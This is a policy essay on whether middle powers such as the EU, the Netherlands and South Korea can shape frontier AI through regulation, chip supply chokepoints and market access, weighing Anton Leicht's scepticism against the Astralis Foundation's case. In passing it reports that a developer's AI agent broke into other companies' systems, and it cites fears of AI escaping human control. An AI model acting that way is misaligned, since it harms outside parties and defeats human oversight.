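The EU's cybersecurity agency was about to receive Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported on 10 September that access had come after a three-month wait. The American order against Anthropic and the negotiations that followed are a more likely cause of the delay than the AI Act.

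### Leicht's objection and the American threats

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht thinks the EU's rules will survive only as long as they are easy to comply with. He accepts that the Code's safety chapter is an effective way to apply the Act, but considers serious enforcement unrealistic "should it become actually burdensome", because a developer that dislikes a rule can ask the US government for help. He adds that such market rules work best while few politicians are paying attention, and that AI rules will not have the time the EU's data-protection law had to become established before meeting much resistance. He also doubts that the Act requires enough disclosure beyond SB 53 to justify the effort. These objections are separate from his wider argument that middle powers should not try to influence AI development at all.

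American threats since 2025 support part of his case:

- In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations.
- In April 2025 the US mission to the EU reportedly urged the Commission to drop the Code of Practice.
- In August 2025 Trump threatened countries that kept such rules with higher tariffs and limits on exports of American chips.
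- In December 2025 the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face restrictions, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral. The State Department also banned a former EU commissioner, Thierry Breton, and four others from entering the country.
- In February 2026 the Trade Representative announced plans for new investigations under Section 301, the law behind the 1985 chip petition, and listed discrimination against American technology companies as a possible subject.

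Smaller states have given way to American pressure. Canada cancelled its tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it and just before the first payments were due. In November, South Korea promised Washington that its laws on digital services would not discriminate against American companies.

The EU has given up less. It published the Code three months after the American mission's request. In September 2025, eleven days after Trump threatened tariffs and chip limits, the EU fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case. In December it fined X €120 million under its law on online platforms. In January 2026 it opened another investigation into X, over sexual images made with its AI tool Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Trump said he might start a Section 301 case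 over the Google fine but had not done so by the end of 2025.

The EU delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Washington welcomed a lighter law, but so did many European companies. In July 2025, dozens of them, including ASML and Mistral, had asked for a pause. The Commission kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models, and those duties matter most to American developers.

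This record suggests that Leicht is wrong about fines that a company can afford and may be right about anything more severe. The Google fine was about 1% of its parent company's annual revenue. The EU has never ordered a leading American model off the European market, and doing so would cost the developer far more and embarrass the White House. The dispute over the research exemption also gives developers legal grounds to resist before they need Washington's help.

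The best reply to Leicht is that much of the Act's value does not depend on such an order. Answering questions, reporting incidents and paying for outside tests cost little for companies that spend billions on training. A developer would look bad if it asked the president to start a trade war over these requirements, especially after its own agent had broken into other companies' systems. Even a government that never withdraws a model can use the answers to learn which safeguards have failed and which hospitals or banks to warn.

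SB 53 does not make the EU's rules redundant. Californian officials receive the incident reports, and European regulators have no right to see them. SB 53 also does not let any authority evaluate a model or stop its sale. The US Congress could override SB 53, but the EU's rules would remain.

American politics may also become slightly less hostile. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters worried about AI and data centres. According to the report, the EU hopes this will help it reach a global agreement. But Trump still controls most trade policy, and Leicht expects that even a Democratic president would not want Europeans to regulate American AI companies.

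### How much the European market is worth

Developers that earn a lot in Europe have less reason to ask Washington for help or to leave the European market. OpenAI and Anthropic have long been private companies, so the best guide is Google's parent, Alphabet. In 2024 it earned 49% of its revenue in the United States and 29% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The EU produces roughly 60% of that region's economic output, so it probably provides about 17% of Alphabet's revenue. By the same method, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia would together add about another 12%.

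This estimate is rough because most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, while frontier developers may depend more on American business customers. If their revenue is split across regions like Alphabet's, the EU provides between 10% and 20% of it, and these six markets together provide a quarter or a little more.

Suppose that a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue and earns 17% of it in the EU. Leaving would cost it $8.5 billion in sales every year, while the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, so a single fine would be a poor reason to leave. But if the developer were short of chips, leaving would reduce its profit much less, because it could use the computing power it saved in Europe to serve customers elsewhere. A market gives its regulator less influence when demand exceeds supply, as Japan's chip buyers also found in 1988.

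In 1986 the United States was in a stronger position than the EU is now. It bought nearly 40% of Japan's exports, more than twice the share of revenue that the EU probably provides to a frontier developer, and Japan could not retaliate on the same scale. The EU has a large market, but the seller's government is now the United States, which can threaten unrelated European industries and the supply of chips. The EU does have one advantage over Japan in 1986, because it wrote the rules itself and its own courts interpret them, so Washington cannot simply impose its own reading.

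Smaller countries have much less to bargain with. South Korea and Canada each probably provide about 2% of a developer's revenue, so a demanding rule that applied only there would give the developer a reason to launch late or not at all. Copying the EU's terms would be safer. If South Korea lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations and accepted the reports that companies already write for the AI Office, it would learn more about frontier models with almost no extra work for the developers.

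## Where the comparison between chips and AI holds and fails

In 1986 the United States made Japan, a weaker ally, change how its companies priced and bought chips. Middle powers that want safer frontier models are instead trying to change what companies in a stronger country do. The dispute with Japan is therefore better evidence of how Washington applies pressure than of how anyone could apply pressure to Washington. Some other differences between the two situations favour middle powers.

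### Goods and online services

AI differs from chips in a way that hurts middle powers. Customers of a closed AI model hold no stock of it and can lose access in an evening, as they did in June 2026. Buyers of memory chips owned them once they arrived, so although the 1986 agreement made the next shipment more expensive, the computers that companies had already built kept working.

Middle powers still sell a physical good in return. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that restrictions on chip supplies hurt buyers at once, because buyers cannot quickly approve new suppliers and production methods, but over time encourage stockpiling, substitution and subsidies for rival industries. Even the initial harm takes months to reach an AI developer.

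### Producers, suppliers and customers

Japan made the chips in dispute, and its companies were also the customers Washington wanted to win over. Today's middle powers make almost no frontier models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI is in American or Chinese hands, and every model in a ranking of the top fifty is American or Chinese. Most middle powers therefore have no rival AI industry for Washington to attack and no leading developer for their own governments to regulate.

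Countries that supply the chip industry have one advantage that Japan lacked in 1986, because advanced chips are now scarce, whereas Japan had too many DRAMs to sell. Dylan reports that ASML builds about 70 EUV machines a year. He expects the machines to become a main bottleneck for AI as demand for computing grows, which would let ASML charge much more for them. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, compares the United States and its partners with China across the technology supply chain. It finds that American dominance in AI chips depends on foreign manufacturers and on sole suppliers in Asia and Europe.

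This scarcity helps the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Canada and Singapore mostly buy, so they have the customer's weakness without the supplier's strength.

### Two leading powers and one protector

Japan had no alternative to the American market in 1986, but a middle power today can buy AI from China as well as the United States. How much that helps depends on how those two countries treat AI. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht expects that if both treat it mainly as a military asset, they will share their best systems only with trusted partners, and other countries will have to choose a patron. If they treat it as a product to sell, a country with enough income can buy from both.

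He thinks middle powers would be in the hardest position if the United States restricted its better models while China sold cheaper ones on generous terms. A country that accepted the Chinese offer could later discover that it needed the American models for its economy or defence.

China is also a weaker second supplier than the phrase "two leading countries" suggests. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Forethought, which published that paper, has also published advice that allies should bargain on Washington's need for help against China, but Washington needs less help as its lead grows. However, much of that lead comes from processors that depend on Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese suppliers, so Washington may still need those countries even if it needs other allies less.

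Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on American strategy, suggests that customers will gain bargaining power. It predicts that the United States will have only a short and probably shrinking period in which to shape how AI spreads. But China also has leverage over these customers. Rhodium Group points to China's hold on critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, which robots and other AI devices need.

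Competition between the United States and China should help middle powers obtain AI on better terms, but it does much less for safety. A customer that moves from an American model to a Chinese one gains no say over how either country's developers test their systems. The two governments have not given other countries much say either. Their presidents met Russia's in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Gideon Rachman wrote in The Straits Times that they agreed on nothing significant.

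Allies' reliance on American military protection is the closest parallel with the 1980s. In both periods, alliances sometimes restrained Washington. The State Department stopped American negotiators from hinting at retaliation against Japan in 1982, and President Biden's commitment to alliances delayed the use of the foreign direct product rule against the Dutch. Both times, the restraint lasted only while the officials who favored it prevailed.

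Unlike chips, AI is becoming part of defence itself. A DRAM embargo would not have stopped Japan from defending its computer networks, but losing a model that finds software flaws weakens a country's defences directly. A dispute about AI can therefore damage an ally's security even if Washington never threatens to withdraw its forces. This hurts middle powers, especially in Europe, where governments also need American support for Ukraine.

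### Speed and open-weight models

Memory chips changed quickly by the standards of the 1980s. The price of a 256K DRAM fell by about 90% in roughly eighteen months, too fast for the quarterly price floors to keep up. AI is changing faster. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would double nearly thirteen times during a five-year agreement like the one with Japan.

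*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) counts governments among the institutions that cannot keep pace with AI development. This hurts any middle power that relies on treaties or detailed legislation. The fast pace may help a supplier, however, because a delay of a few months does more harm to a developer when its rivals are only a few months behind.

Customers can now also download an open-weight model, whereas computer makers short of DRAM in 1988 had to wait for South Korean firms to expand. Rhodium Group describes businesses that use open-weight models for routine tasks and pay for frontier models only for the hardest work. It thinks the backlash against the shutdown of Fable 5 made this approach more attractive.

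Leicht suggests that if criminals did enough damage with open-weight models, even China might publish fewer of them, and the free alternatives would then fall further behind the best models.

Open-weight models help middle powers keep access to AI, but they also make oversight harder. No government can recall a published model or force everyone who has downloaded it to keep its safeguards. A developer that faces strict tests can also complain, with some justification, that a free competing model faces none.

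### Carnegie's four scenarios

In October 2026, Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment based a framework on two of these uncertainties: how fast the frontier advances and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning how much better the leading models are than cheap or freely downloadable ones. Each can be high or low, which gives four possible worlds.

The scenario called "Chokepoint World" combines fast progress with a large gap. Enormous computing power brings dramatic improvements that only one company or a small group can achieve. These companies keep their methods secret and stop rivals from training cheaper models on their outputs. Export controls preserve the American lead in chips, and China falls further behind. As models gain military uses, American security agencies push to limit who can have them. Allied governments might keep some access for their own agencies,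 but the public would lose access to the best systems.

The other scenarios are "Tiered Access" (slow progress, large gap), "Transform or Die" (fast progress, small gap) and "Adopt for Advantage" (slow progress, small gap). These differences in the speed of progress and the size of the gap suggest that different means of influence would be effective in each.

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | What is likely to pay | Reason |
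|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Scarce supplies and other ties that make a cut-off costly | Washington has the means and the motive to ration its best models |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Alliances, secure data centres and written access terms | Access depends on trust, and governments have time to negotiate |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Rapid adoption, cyber defence and skilled evaluators | Attackers and competitors soon have strong models too |
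| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Market rules, public purchasing and wide adoption | Customers can switch suppliers, and regulators can keep up |

Winter-Levy and his co-authors think a supply position is valuable in almost all of these scenarios, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. One reason is that a government cannot know which scenario it will face. The variables are linked, since heavy spending on computing could produce both fast progress and a large gap, and the world could move from one scenario to another. They note that Taiwan would be worse off today if it had waited for certainty before investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

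Cheap open-weight models and expensive closed ones both run on chips, so the companies that supply chip factories earn money either way. Chatham House recommends that countries with industrial strengths concentrate on becoming indispensable at one stage of the supply chain.

Carnegie's two variables don't cover whether chips will stay scarce, which Leicht treats as a separate uncertainty. In 2025 he estimated that new AI chips from Huawei and Amazon would equal nearly a tenth of all the AI chips added in 2024. If computing power became plentiful, withholding chips would give a government much less influence in any of the four worlds. ASML would lose less than Nvidia, because Nvidia's competitors outside China need advanced lithography machines too.

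### Keeping access and changing policy

Dylan's interviews with former officials are hard to reconcile with this advice. He found that even ASML gave the Dutch little leverage on its own, and none of the former American officials he interviewed mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. The advice may still be compatible with his findings, because protecting access to American models requires less of Washington than changing its policy does.

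Suppose American officials think there is a one-in-ten chance that an ally would halt its supplies, and that this would cost the United States $20 billion. The threat then has an expected cost of $2 billion, so officials would give up a measure worth $1 billion to them but go ahead with one worth $5 billion. Washington would gain very little by cutting Dutch or Japanese hospitals off from American AI, so a modest threat might prevent it. Denying China advanced chips and keeping control over American developers matter far more to Washington, and the same threat would not change either policy.

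In the Dutch talks, the Netherlands was resisting controls that Washington considered vital to its competition with China. That is harder than protecting Dutch access to AI models, so the talks are weak evidence about whether the Netherlands could use ASML to protect that access.

But the threat in this example deters officials only if they believe the ally might carry it out, and the interviews suggest that they put the chance close to zero. One former official found it hard to imagine the Dutch retaliating at all. The June order is also discouraging, because users in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. No public account shows that these countries' supply positions brought the model back sooner.

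Carnegie's advice can therefore be right about investment even if a chokepoint offers less protection than Carnegie hopes. A government that also wants protection has to make its threat to cut off supplies believable, which means preparing for retaliation and settling who would make the decision. Casteels objects to Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk's argument that American reliance on Dutch cooperation gives Europe leverage, because the Netherlands, not Europe, controls the export licences.

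### Leicht's case for a change of priorities

Anton Leicht argues that funders, researchers and campaigners who worry about catastrophic risks from AI should stop trying to influence American and Chinese developers through middle powers and spend the effort elsewhere. This is partly because of his doubts about enforcing the EU's rules. He also thinks the United Nations has no real power over an issue when a major power objects, and that most of the people who make important decisions about AI have never heard of the campaign for "red lines" there. He credits Conjecture and ControlAI with honesty about what stopping superintelligence would take, but thinks their plan is politically impossible for that reason.

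Leicht believes these efforts also do harm. Opponents in the United States can dismiss safety rules as "European-style", and campaigners who announce that they want foreign laws to constrain American companies make treaties harder to negotiate. The campaigners also lose credibility in their own countries by asking governments to use scarce influence on a benefit for the whole world, which leaves them with less say on matters their governments could decide.

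He recommends starting with misuse. Criminals will see people in rich middle powers as attractive targets, and governments there may be slow to prepare. Since these governments cannot regulate the models where they are developed, he expects them to be willing to pay for defences once they understand the threat. Europe and parts of East Asia are already rearming, which gives them budgets and a political reason to develop defensive technology.

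The economic argument is that the United States can tax its AI developers and share the proceeds with people who lose their jobs, while a middle power might lose the same jobs and see the profits go abroad. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, adds that governments in that position could behave dangerously, perhaps by accepting Chinese infrastructure on ruinous terms or blocking ASML's exports in a desperate attempt to slow AI. Helping them prepare would therefore make the world safer as well as richer.

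He does not rule out that middle powers could eventually influence how AI is developed. If they became strong by pursuing their own interests, they might one day be a third centre of power in AI. He would even like some safety organisations to keep their present approach, partly to preserve disagreement within the movement.

Leicht's later proposal for Europe, the "Alliance Engine", would combine European industrial data and skills with American frontier models. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues that this would deepen Europe's dependence on American companies, and rejects the idea that frontier models are the source of all value. A government could therefore follow Leicht in putting its own economy first and still refuse to build that economy around American models.

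### The case for continuing

Astralis Foundation, which Leicht advises, is funding some of the work he considers misdirected. Julian Hazell and Oscar Delaney drafted its call for proposals, which covers building leverage, using it to make AI safer, and helping the great powers coordinate. They expect AI that can automate AI research within a decade, possibly much sooner. They warn of new weapons, power that nobody could check, and AI systems that escape human control and could even cause extinction.

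They cite the EU's AI Act as the source of the first binding rules aimed at frontier companies and Britain's institute as a model that other governments copied. These examples show that middle powers can build institutions that developers deal with, but not that the resulting models are safer.

The better argument for continuing to seek influence over frontier AI is that national resilience cannot deal with every risk. Stronger hospital networks would help against criminals, but they would be of little use if a developer lost control of a system far more capable than people. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* also assumes, as the Conjecture and ControlAI plan does, that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. If so, a middle power that had concentrated on its own economy would by then have no way to influence the outcome.

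In that forecast, access to AI overwhelmingly decides events. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is more cautious. It predicts that the gap between middle and great powers will grow, but that the leading powers will still depend on outside resources and other countries, and will struggle to adopt AI at home. If RAND is right, middle powers would keep some influence for longer.

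The choice is also less stark than either side suggests. Britain's institute measured the danger of a frontier model when it tested Mythos Preview, and the same work produced advice on how British organisations could protect themselves. A government that funds good evaluators gets some resilience even if no developer changes its plans.

### Where the two sides disagree

Events could settle some of the dispute. The EU has not yet ordered a leading American model off its market, so nobody knows whether Washington would retaliate hard enough to reverse such an order. Leicht's claim that foreign regulation damages the safety cause in the United States is easier to check, and recent events do not support it well. Six American companies agreed to outside audits in the White House accord about five weeks after the AI Office sent its first formal requests. The accord probably had domestic causes,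 but European enforcement did not prevent it.

They also differ on timing. Leicht wants middle powers to build strength first and seek influence later, while the Astralis call has a section headed "The window is closing". Leicht's order makes sense if AI takes fifteen years to automate its own research, because a government with a stronger economy would have more to bargain with. If it takes only two or three, few countries could rebuild their industries in time for the most important decisions. The speed of progress, Carnegie's first variable, therefore matters as much to this disagreement as to the value of chokepoints.

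People who agreed on all of this would still disagree about aims. Suppose the Netherlands could obtain one concession from Washington, either guaranteed access to frontier models for Dutch users or compulsory outside tests for every American developer. Leicht's argument favours access, because a government answers to its own citizens and needs their support. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility would choose the tests, even though countries that had given up nothing in return would benefit equally.

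Leicht acknowledges that some campaigners regard preventing extinction as every government's first national interest, but argues that nobody has had much success persuading others of this. That political judgment may already be becoming outdated, since Andy Burnham has made human control of AI the first guardrail of the agreement he wants from the G20.
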